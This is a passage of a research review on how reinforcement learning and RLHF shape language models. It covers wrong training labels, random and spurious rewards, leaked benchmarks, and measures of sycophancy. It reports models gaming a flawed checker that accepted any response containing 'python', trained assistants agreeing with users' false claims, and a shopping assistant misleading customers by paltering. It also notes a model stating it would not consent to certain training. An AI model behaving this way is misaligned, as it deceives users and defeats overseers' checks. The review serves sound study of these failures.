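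*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation it credits to Brian Huang. To write a token, a model has to build a hidden state similar to that token's output vector, a list of numbers that the last step compares with the hidden state. For the seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". No token has that vector, so the comparison favours a token with a similar one, such as a fish or horse emoji. Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model can read it, reject it and try again.

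These loops show that a model can repeatedly miss its target, and comment on it, without a wrong label or a memorised answer. Capital letters and apologies are therefore weak evidence about the cause, and the wrong outputs themselves are better evidence. GPT-5 had no right token and drifted between several wrong ones. Opus 4.6 had a token for 24 and used it six times, but kept returning to 48. Failing to find the right token wouldn't make a model favour one particular wrong number, but having memorised that number would.

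### Emotion features and distress

The language in these transcripts raises the question of whether anything inside the model corresponds to distress. Anthropic found several sparse autoencoder features in Opus 4.6 that it describes as suggesting emotion. One feature, associated with panic and anxiety, was active during thrashing, but also in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that this feature was active in about 0.5% of RL episodes, not counting spurious activations. If thrashing occurred in about 0.03% of transcripts, the feature was active more than ten times as often.

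Another feature, for self-deprecating admissions of mistakes such as typing errors, was active in many thrashing transcripts. A frustration feature was active in some of them, and also when the model got stuck on an integral because each approach led back to the equation *I* = *I*. The model wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and then called the symmetry amazing.

Anthropic measured the activity of emotion vectors, which are directions in the hidden states associated with emotion concepts, in Mythos Preview and averaged it over 40 examples of thrashing. The "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" vectors spiked when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the loop, and returned to baseline when it recovered. The "safe", "content" and "calm" vectors showed the opposite pattern.

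The hidden states change in a regular way over an episode, but this is much weaker evidence of distress than it may seem. Anthropic's description of thrashing includes the anger and distress that the model expresses, so the 40 examples were bound to contain angry text. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic warns that such representations respond to surface wording and context, although it also has evidence that they drive behaviour. Wording alone would be a poor explanation if the spike began before the first angry word, but an average that rises at "the first wrong answer" doesn't show which came first. Silent switches like those in Opus 4.5 would make a useful comparison, because they involve a similar conflict without the complaints.

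The emotion vectors can also activate without a conflict between answers, and repeated failure seems to be enough to activate them. When a tool returned no output, Mythos Preview tried 847 times to get around the problem. The "frustrated" vector peaked early and the "desperate" vector rose gradually, although no memorised answer was involved.

The models' own testimony adds little. One instance of Opus 4.6 said that thrashing might be a genuinely bad experience, because it would mean "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it". Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed, so those instances may have been repeating Anthropic's interpretation. Opus 4.8 said in interviews that it wouldn't consent to RL on environments known to be broken, but it had also read a draft of its system card. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* argues that Opus 4.7 answers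 welfare questions as if it had been trained on how to answer them.

Signs of negative affect can be useful even if the model feels nothing. Anthropic sometimes used them to find and fix badly framed training tasks. If a model derives 24 but answers 48 and writes objections to that answer, there is good reason to check the label.

### Evidence from selected transcripts

The triangle case is a single transcript, but it is enough to show that a model can derive the right answer and box the wrong one in the same response, after training that rewarded the wrong one. It also counts against the strongest form of the rewriting account for this problem, because the model can still compute 24. It doesn't distinguish the override account from the selection account, since both allow a recalled 48 to compete with a derived 24.

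The transcripts can't show how often wrong labels have this effect. Suppose one label in 100 were wrong and all thrashing occurred on those problems. A thrashing rate of 0.01% would then mean the model thrashed in only 1% of its responses to mislabelled problems. In the other 99% it might have ignored the label, switched answers silently, or learned bad reasoning that led to the rewarded answer. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish these outcomes, although they matter more than thrashing for understanding what RL usually does.

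The search method also favours dramatic cases. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had another Claude model summarise training transcripts and rate each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. A summary is likely to mention talk of demons and possessed fingers, but could easily miss one changed number at the end of a long calculation. The 1% and 0.01% figures come from different models and sets of transcripts, so their ratio means little, but they do suggest that silent switches are much more common than thrashing.

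The 70% drop from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is similarly hard to interpret. It could have come from cleaner labels, a different mix of tasks, fewer passes over the same problems, or a model that produces fewer complaints about its mistakes. Anthropic trained the models, selected the transcripts and holds the labels, so outsiders can't check which of these caused the drop. But they can plant wrong labels in the training data of smaller models and compare the results with training on correct ones.

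## Training experiments with wrong, random and leaked answers

Researchers can use small models to examine in detail how a model learns wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained tiny language models from scratch to add two four-digit numbers, and gave 5% of the training sums a wrong answer. Every digit of the wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the true sum, so the models couldn't get any part of it by adding and had to memorise it.

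This experiment used imitation training rather than RL, and the models wrote no reasoning, so any conflict had to be between their hidden states and their answers. It is still useful here because it shows what can happen to a correct computation when a model has to learn a wrong result.

### What happened to the addition

Du and colleagues trained their main model, which had four layers, on 40,000 sums, 2,000 of them mislabelled. The model went through the full set about 600 times, and they tracked the first digit of its answers. By step 4,000 of 12,000, it gave the true first digit for almost all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their true answers. After about step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong labels. By the end, it reproduced nearly all of them and still added new pairs of numbers correctly.

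Du and colleagues considered two hypotheses about the trained model. The "switching mechanisms" hypothesis is that the model recognises a mislabelled addition problem and retrieves the memorised answer without adding. The "selective outputting" hypothesis is that the model always adds, then replaces the result with the memorised answer if the problem was mislabelled. If the model skips the addition, researchers should not be able to read the true sum from its hidden states.

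At layer 2, the logit lens gave the true first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At layer 3, the last layer, it gave the true digit for almost none of them and the memorised digit for almost all. The researchers saw the same two stages in a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, when they trained it from scratch on the same task.

The memorised answer also depended on a single token. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model usually wrote the rest of the correct sum.

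A second task showed that the correct computation and the wrong answer aren't separate, although the results so far look like the override account, in which the model still computes the correct answer but gives a wrong one. The task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where the model has to find Adam's mentor, Drew (the bridge entity), and then Drew's crush, Helen. A model that has memorised a wrong answer to the whole question doesn't need to identify Drew.

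Du and colleagues trained a probe to read the bridge entity from the hidden states, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time. The model then became much worse at new questions, as expected. It also became substantially less likely to give its memorised wrong answers, especially when the directions were deleted at layer 2. The memorised answers therefore depended partly on the bridge entity, an intermediate result of the reasoning they contradicted.

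The researchers could see how this worked in individual neurons of the addition model. One neuron was strongly active when a sum lay between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The true sum of 3536 and 4028 is 7564, and the neuron's activation on this problem fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 after the model had memorised the wrong answer, 6108. The neuron's overall pattern hardly changed. Du and colleagues call these local exceptions "outlier heuristics". When they put activations from before memorisation back into the finished model, the memorised answers weakened sharply, but new sums were barely affected.

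This is good evidence that a wrong label can leave a correct computation largely intact, but weaker evidence about how the two interact in other models. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) also trained models on arithmetic with some wrong labels. Its models quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training data but learned to handle new problems only much later, so they can't have used a finished ability to add when they memorized the answers. A language model that enters RL can usually do the arithmetic already, so it is probably closer to the models in *Reason to Rote*, where that ability came first.

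### A wrong label that the model never writes

In imitation training, every pass over a mislabelled arithmetic problem makes the wrong answer more probable, even if the model would never have written it. RL can reinforce a wrong answer only after the model has sampled it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) therefore divides wrong labels into "active" ones, which the model can produce, and "inactive" ones, which it can't.

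If a label is inactive, no response earns a reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO. Most of the arbitrary four-digit numbers in *Reason to Rote* would probably be inactive for a model that can add. The 48 in the triangle problem is much more likely to be active, because a model that omits the halving step will write it.

The results of RL experiments with wrong labels depend heavily on where the labels come from. A model learns little from most problems labelled with random numbers, but it can learn from problems labelled with the wrong answers it already gives most often.

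### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded such mistakes in *Spurious Rewards*. They took the most frequent answer that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, gave to each training problem. They kept only the problems where that answer was wrong, then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding responses that matched the wrong answer.

Before RL, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Training on correct labels raised this by 29.1 points. Training only on wrong labels raised it by 24.1 points. Rewarding each response at random, with a probability of one half, raised it by 21.4 points.

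The gain from wrong labels is surprising, since a wrong label should penalise correct reasoning. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to right, so the rewarded reasoning was mostly sound. They also suggest that the model benefited from having to state its answer in a form the checker could extract, which is useful on any test. Both suggestions are plausible. They are also consistent with the theory, because training can penalise correct reasoning on the mislabelled problems and still improve the model's habits on other problems. MATH-500 accuracy does not measure how the model now answers the problems it was trained on.

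The gain from random rewards is harder to explain, because a response's advantage doesn't depend on its content and averages zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a common refinement of the GRPO update. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20%, since the response was sampled, clipping stops the update from pushing it further in the same direction.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that had a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks an upward push. Its lower limit is 0.68. Below that, clipping blocks downward pushes but not upward ones, so the average push is up. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both of which it can reach, so clipping can block pushes in either direction. Over many updates, random rewards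 make the model's likely tokens even more likely.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was likely to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. RL with random or wrong rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. Before RL, 60.9% of responses with code were correct, compared with a much smaller share of those without it.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether the code caused the gain. Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any RL. The same opening lowered the accuracy of the more general Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points. When they withheld reward from any response containing "python", rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B merely for boxing an answer no longer helped. But rewarding answers that matched wrong labels still helped just as much on MATH-500, so code accounts for only part of that reward's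 effect.

These experiments are some of the best evidence for the selection account. A random reward can't teach a model which answers or methods are right, so any improvement must come from behaviour the model already had. But the experiments don't show which behaviour that is, and one possibility is that the model is recalling the answers.

### Leaked problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested for recall by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. The contrast is hard to explain unless MATH-500 problems, and probably their solutions, were in Qwen's training data.

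They also found that part of the apparent gain came from formatting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much worse when the problem is in the official chat template, and RL mostly brought it up to the accuracy it already had without the template.

For a test that couldn't have leaked, they generated random arithmetic expressions and called the collection RandomCalculation. The answers are often long decimals, so a reward for exact matches would almost never be 1. They used partial credit instead. For a model's answer *a* and a true answer *b*, and leaving out a tiny constant, the reward was

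$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

An answer that missed 8,586 by 0.5 would get about 0.75.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards and rewards for common wrong answers gave small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, but these gains faded on ten-step ones. When the researchers inverted the reward so that worse answers scored higher, performance collapsed.

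Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked problems explain the gains on MATH-500. Their audit makes it unsafe to treat those gains as evidence of better reasoning. Their test on unleaked problems is less decisive, because it also changed the kind of problem and the reward. The new problems were long decimal arithmetic, where a model may have fewer good habits for training to amplify.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mirage or Method?* that what matters is whether the model is already good at the task, which they measured by Pass@K, regardless of whether the task was leaked. Besides mathematics, they used KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither model could exactly complete a truncated problem from the Operation tasks they checked. The table gives accuracy in percent before RL and after training with each type of reward.

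| Model and test | Before RL | Correct reward | Random reward | Incorrect reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Counterfactual | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH (general reasoning) | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
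| Llama-3.1-8B, Counterfactual | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 83.2 |

The Operation results clearly contradict the claim that spurious rewards only help when answers have leaked. Both models improved, and rewarding incorrect answers worked slightly better than rewarding at random for both. The Counterfactual results fit the theory less well. The researchers consider both models good at this task, yet rewarding incorrect answers made both worse.

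Since then, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) has reported gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finds the clipping bias too small to explain these gains. It also argues that its training problems had not leaked, but this doesn't rule out leakage as an explanation, because the leak that Wu, Zhang and colleagues found was in the test problems.

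*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2, an open model, on strings of random tokens instead of maths problems. Each string came after an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the model then received a random reward. Its accuracy on real problems held out from training rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was very different. The model can't have been recalling answers from training, because the random strings had no answers. Part of the improvement might come simply from putting the answer on the right line.

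Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved. In all the competing explanations, though, RL strengthens a behaviour that was there before training, whether that is writing code, formatting answers or recalling a leaked answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside Qwen2.5 for the route that retrieves stored answers. Benchmark accuracy alone can't distinguish good habits from recall, because both can improve the score.

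### How many wrong labels RL tolerates

Studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about what happens when some of the training labels are wrong. This case matters more in practice because developers rarely train on only wrong labels.

In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concludes that wrong labels badly harm training. It took its wrong labels from the model's own errors and rechecked that they were wrong.

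A reversed reward gives full marks to any wrong answer, so there is no particular answer to memorise. A wrong label taken from the model's own errors instead rewards one specific answer that the model already tends to give.

The measured damage also depends on the baseline. Gupta and Joshi report that, compared with training on correct labels, wrong labels of the second sort lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the labels and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them. *Spurious Rewards* found a similar shortfall, 5 points on MATH-500, but described the result as a gain because it compared the trained model with the original.

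Training on wrong labels also lowered the model's Pass@K below the original model's for *K* above 1. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a model trained on correct labels fell behind only at large *K*. This is some evidence for the rewriting account, since the drop extends to problems outside the training set. But the drop may only mean that the model's answers became less varied.

With half of the labels wrong, five newer training algorithms performed no better than plain GRPO, and accuracy on AIME problems showed signs of collapse after 400 steps. Responses also became shorter, which could mean that the model was recalling more and deriving less, or that it had learned to give up early.

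*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) has the most relevant result for the triangle problem. The researchers replaced a fraction of the correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answers. In mathematics and science, training with up to 70% wrong labels only slightly reduced Qwen's performance on test problems. On graph problems, its performance degraded at 50%, as Llama's did.

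Llama's training reward on mathematics was almost the same whatever the fraction of wrong labels. A model can earn that much reward on mislabelled problems only by giving the wrong answers, so Llama learned them about as readily as the right ones. The researchers take this as evidence of memorisation. This controlled experiment shows that RL can teach a model wrong answers on a large scale, as Anthropic believes it did with Claude Opus 4.6. But the reward depends only on final answers, so Llama might have derived the right result and then written the wrong label, or learned bad reasoning that led to that label.

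A flawed checker can do much more harm than wrong labels if one trick works on every problem, because the model needs to discover the trick only once but has to learn wrong labels problem by problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker accepted any response that contained the word "python". The model ended up with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted any response that began with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

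### False statements in rewarded reasoning

Because RL gives every token equal credit, it should also reinforce parts of the reasoning that did not contribute to the answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested this in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, using false statements that models made while reasoning about factual questions.

In one illustration, a model writes that Mount Everest might be in Arizona, then writes that it isn't, and eventually gives the correct answer, Mount Everest. The answer earns a reward, and the training update makes the whole response more probable, including the text about Arizona.

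They trained six Qwen and Olmo models with GRPO in a single pass over 3,609 questions. One set was general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, and the other was questions from QuALITY about long texts that the models had studied in an earlier stage of training. GPT-4.1-mini picked false statements out of responses with correct final answers and turned each one into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement and three plausible alternatives as the options.

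For a false statement *h* that the model wrote at point *p* in training, the memorisation score is

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) \;-\; a(M_p, h)$$

Here *M*ⱼ is the model at checkpoint *j*, *T* is the last checkpoint, and *a* is 1 if the model picks *h* and 0 if it doesn't. If the model didn't pick Arizona before the update but did at three of the six checkpoints after it, the score would be 0.5.

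The average score was 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements about questions the models never trained on. After the update, the models also became much more likely to generate the rewarded statements, so the effect isn't just a result of the multiple-choice format. It persisted through a second pass over the questions. When the researchers replaced one alternative with "None of the above", the models became 7.23 points less likely to choose that option after the update, even though it was correct.

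On TriviaQA, models memorised retracted and unretracted falsehoods about equally, with a gap of at most 0.18 points for any model. The update formula predicts this, because a retraction doesn't change the credit that earlier tokens receive. The result also suggests that if a model writes objections to a number during answer thrashing, they wouldn't stop RL from reinforcing that number.

The scores were generally higher for harder questions, where fewer responses in the group were correct. This is likely because GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes, which also reinforces any false statements they contain.

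Atmakuru and Goyal also repeated the QuALITY experiment with a KL penalty, and the average score fell only from 5.66 to 5.14. The penalty's weight, 0.001, is common in practice but is only a fortieth of the weight in *DeepSeekMath*. The experiment shows that a typical penalty doesn't prevent this memorisation, but it didn't test a strong one.

A rise of about five points is modest, and picking a statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. The result is still important because a single pass was enough to strengthen particular false statements that the reward had not targeted. The comparison with untrained questions rules out a general drift in the models, but it can't by itself separate the effect of reward from that of training on the same topic. A comparison with false statements from penalised responses would separate the two better.

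### Correct answers that arrive too early

When the label is correct, a gap in the derivation may be the only visible sign that the model recalled the answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines such gaps in Qwen3-4B after RL that rewarded only correct final answers. In one solution, the model fails twice to find a pair of functions, then writes down the right pair with no derivation and checks only the case *n* = 1. The researchers call such a jump a Miracle Step.

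Four annotators with mathematical training reviewed four of the model's responses to each of 170 problems. They sorted the correct answers with flawed reasoning into six types. The flaw was often ordinary carelessness. The most common type, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by a variable that might be zero. Another 21 cases were Miracle Steps.

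To test whether the model was recalling the answers, the researchers had it answer without reasoning and checked whether the correct answer was among its 64 most likely ones. It was for 83% of the Miracle Step cases and 63% of the other flawed solutions. That difference is consistent with recall. But many answers are small whole numbers, so the correct one could be among 64 candidates without recall, and the researchers describe the link as a correlation. They had no record of what was in the model's training data.

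They then replaced the reward's check on the final answer with a score for the whole response. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric, a list of what a sound solution must establish. A smaller model compared each response with the rubric and scored it from 0 to 10. Among other things, the rubrics required an explicit link between one step and the next.

In otherwise identical training runs, the rubric reward cut Miracle Steps by 71%, from 175 to 50. On the 2024 AIME, the chance of at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. But errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers put this down to longer solutions, which leave more room for slips.

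The two runs differed only in the reward, so this is causal evidence that rewarding only final answers leaves more unexplained jumps than rewarding the derivation does. The original model might have made these jumps too, so the comparison doesn't show that RL created them. It also doesn't show that the rubric-trained model recalls less, since a model could still recall the answer and learn to write a convincing path to it.

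These results also depend on the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both wrote the rubrics and decided which solutions were sound. It rejected 295 of the 304 solutions that human annotators had found flawed, but also 93 of the 555 they had accepted. The researchers found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model.

### The missing comparison

No published RL experiment seems to have trained a model on deliberately wrong labels and then compared the model's reasoning with its final answers. An appendix may contain such a comparison, but the main results in this area are accuracies and reward curves.

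The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would plant wrong labels in a set of problems the model can already solve, choosing some labels from its common mistakes and others at random. At regular intervals during RL, they would sample many responses to each mislabelled problem and record both the result the reasoning reaches and the answer in the box. For a triangle problem with a true answer of 24 and a label of 48, the informative outcomes would be these:

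| Reasoning reaches | Model answers | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | The wrong label hasn't taken hold in this response |
| 24 | 48 | A habit or a recalled answer wins over intact reasoning |
| 48 | 48 | Training has changed the reasoning, or the model has fitted its reasoning to a recalled answer |

Repeating the test with new numbers would help with the last row, because only a bad method should carry over to other triangles. Distinguishing the override account from the selection account would also require measurements from before RL.

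Much of the work may already be done, because the Llama runs in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* produced a model that gives wrong labels when asked. Its responses to those problems contain the reasoning someone would need to read.

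## Habits learned from reward models that score responses

A reward model scores every response by the same learned rule, so a flaw in that rule can reward the same habit on thousands of unrelated prompts, whereas a wrong label rewards one answer to one problem. Training a language model with a reward model learned from people's preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

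### How a shared feature earns reward

The Bradley–Terry model is the rule that turns two scores into a probability of preference. For each pair in which people chose response A over response B, training reduces

$$-\log \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Each training step raises *r*<sub>A</sub>, the score of the chosen response, and lowers *r*<sub>B</sub>, the score of the rejected one. The strength of the step is 1 − σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), which is the probability the reward model assigns to B being the preferred response. Only the difference between the scores matters, so anything that contributes equally to both cancels out. A feature that appears more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones tends to gain a positive weight, even if people chose those responses for some other reason.

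In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in 2,500 pairs of responses from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list, people chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. A reward model that scored responses only on whether they used a list would match the 65.5% by giving lists a bonus of 0.64 points, since σ(0.64) is about 0.655. The same calculation for jargon gives a bonus of 0.18.

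The responses with lists may also have had better content, so these percentages don't show that people like lists for their own sake. To separate the two, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses so that one feature became stronger and the rest stayed roughly the same. They then collected human judgements on 100 such pairs for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user.

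Reward models and language models acting as judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. For reward models, the disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model, so people mildly disliked these features when little else changed, while the reward model scored responses with them higher. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated response lost reduced the disagreement only to 32.5%.

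### When style outweighs correctness

A rewarded feature conflicts with the right answer when a response can't have both. For example, if a user has made a mistake and the reward model gives points for agreeing, a response can't both agree with the user and be correct. A bonus for lists doesn't have to produce wrong answers, because a model can put the right answer in a list and be rewarded for both.

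Suppose a user proposes an area for the triangle whose true area is 24. The reward model gives 1 point for a correct response and 1.5 points for agreeing with the user.

| User's proposal | Response | Correctness | Agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Agrees | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 24 | Disagrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | Agrees | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 48 | Corrects it to 24 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agreeable response scores higher in both cases. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply that people would choose the wrong but agreeable response over the correction 62% of the time.

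The effect on the trained model can be much larger than this preference. Say the model agrees with the false 48 in 10% of its responses before RL. Under a KL penalty of weight λ, the optimal model's odds of agreeing are *e*^(0.5/λ) times the original odds. Agreement rises to 58% with λ = 0.2 and to 94% with λ = 0.1.

GRPO can make even a tiny bonus matter, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group. If seven of eight responses correct the user and one agrees, the agreeing response gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the gap is 0.5 points or 0.01. (Real scores also vary for other reasons, which dilutes a small gap.)

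Nothing in this example pushes the model to lose the ability to compute 24, because the correct result still earns a point and the ability remains useful whenever the user hasn't proposed an answer. The override account is therefore more plausible here than when the label is wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that an idealised form of RLHF makes agreement with a false claim more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of *e* to the power of *r*/λ than correcting ones do. Because the exponential gives high scores more weight, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase agreement even if most agreeing responses score badly. The change shrinks towards zero if the starting model almost never agrees with the claim, which fits the selection account.

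Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models meet the condition, using questions in which the user states or implies a wrong answer. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several responses from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

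These reward models scored correction higher than agreement on most prompts, but an average over all prompts would hide the minority where agreement scored higher. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents it from increasing. In the triangle example, the penalty would be 0.5 points, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to 10%. They haven't tested the penalty in a full training run, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false claim.

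### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreement at the expense of accuracy. Much of the work on its link to preference data goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which found sycophancy in five AI assistants. The paper also found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one. Many later researchers took preference training to be the main cause of sycophancy.

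Newer evidence supports only part of that view. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 snapshots from five model families, including base models with no training after pretraining. They placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured the model's probabilities at the point where it would give its answer.

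They measured the gap, which is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one before the suggestion appears, and the push, which is how much the suggestion reduces this gap. A suggestion can change the answer to the one it names only if the push is at least as large as the gap. If a suggestion pushes two models equally, by 2, the one with a gap of 1 will switch and the one with a gap of 3 won't. Counting changed answers therefore mixes the suggestion's effect with the model's initial confidence.

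Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's, so RLHF can't have created this tendency. But base models largely kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason. Every later snapshot changed its answer more often than its base model did, even when the researchers compared answers held with equal firmness.

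Those later snapshots included some that had only imitated example responses. So a model can learn to give in to objections without a reward model, although the examples it imitates may come from models that went through RLHF. When the objection named a different answer, most of the later snapshots abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model weighing the objection as evidence should keep its firmest answers. This pattern also looks like an output habit that an objection triggers. Other forms of sycophancy may work differently, since *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) found three that look similar in text but are easy to tell apart in the hidden states.

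### Beliefs and claims in a simulated shop

A changed answer doesn't show whether the model still has the right one. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) investigates this by comparing what a model asserts with what it appears to believe. The paper takes the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for what people say when they don't care whether it is true.

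Their Bullshit Index measures how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs. The belief *p* is the probability that the model gives to a statement when researchers ask about it in a multiple-choice question. The claim *y* is 1 if the model asserts the statement in its response to the user and 0 if it denies it. The index is

$$BI = 1 - |r_{pb}|, \qquad r_{pb} = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

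Here μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>0</sub> are the model's average beliefs in the statements it asserts and denies, σ<sub>p</sub> is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it asserts. An index near 1 means that the model's claims are almost unrelated to its beliefs. A consistent liar and a consistently honest model would both score near 0, because their claims depend on their beliefs.

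In the experiment, the model acts as a shopping assistant. A customer wants a product with a particular feature and can see only the prices. The assistant's private information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it lacks the feature, or doesn't mention the feature. The researchers built 3,600 such scenarios and used another model to classify what the assistant told the customer. They compared two Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

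| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one of the published dialogues, a customer insists on a television with an OLED display. Llama-2-7B originally replied that the panel type of two televisions wasn't specified. After RLHF, it replied that the same two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

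The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, in the words of the *Machine Bullshit* project page, rather than confused about it.

In log-odds, RLHF raised the table's rates of positive claims by 1.8 when the feature was present, 3.0 when it was unknown and 2.8 when it was absent. The gap between "present" and "absent" shrank from 4.0 to 3.0, so about three-quarters of it remained, and Llama-2-7B kept a similar share. This is roughly what would happen if training added a constant bias towards claiming the feature was present, while the underlying judgement still responded to the facts. The pattern favours the override account, although averages over many scenarios can't show that every individual judgement was preserved.

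It also means the index can exaggerate indifference. Suppose a model assigns statements probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and asserts every statement above a cut-off. The index is 0.13 with a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.48 with a cut-off of 0.1, although the model's beliefs determine every claim in both cases. Some of the measured rise could therefore come from a badly placed cut-off, like the one that made Qwen3-0.6B answer YES to everything.

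The belief measure is also limited because it comes from asking the same trained model a second question, and RLHF may have changed that answer too. A probe on the hidden states would be a more independent check.

The training did achieve its aim. More than 80% of responses now received a perfect satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. But Liang and colleagues also found much more paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Its estimated cost to the customer nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale of how well the purchase served the customer. A check for false statements would miss this. (Human raters agreed poorly about such categories, so the counts of paltering are less reliable than the figures for claims about features.)

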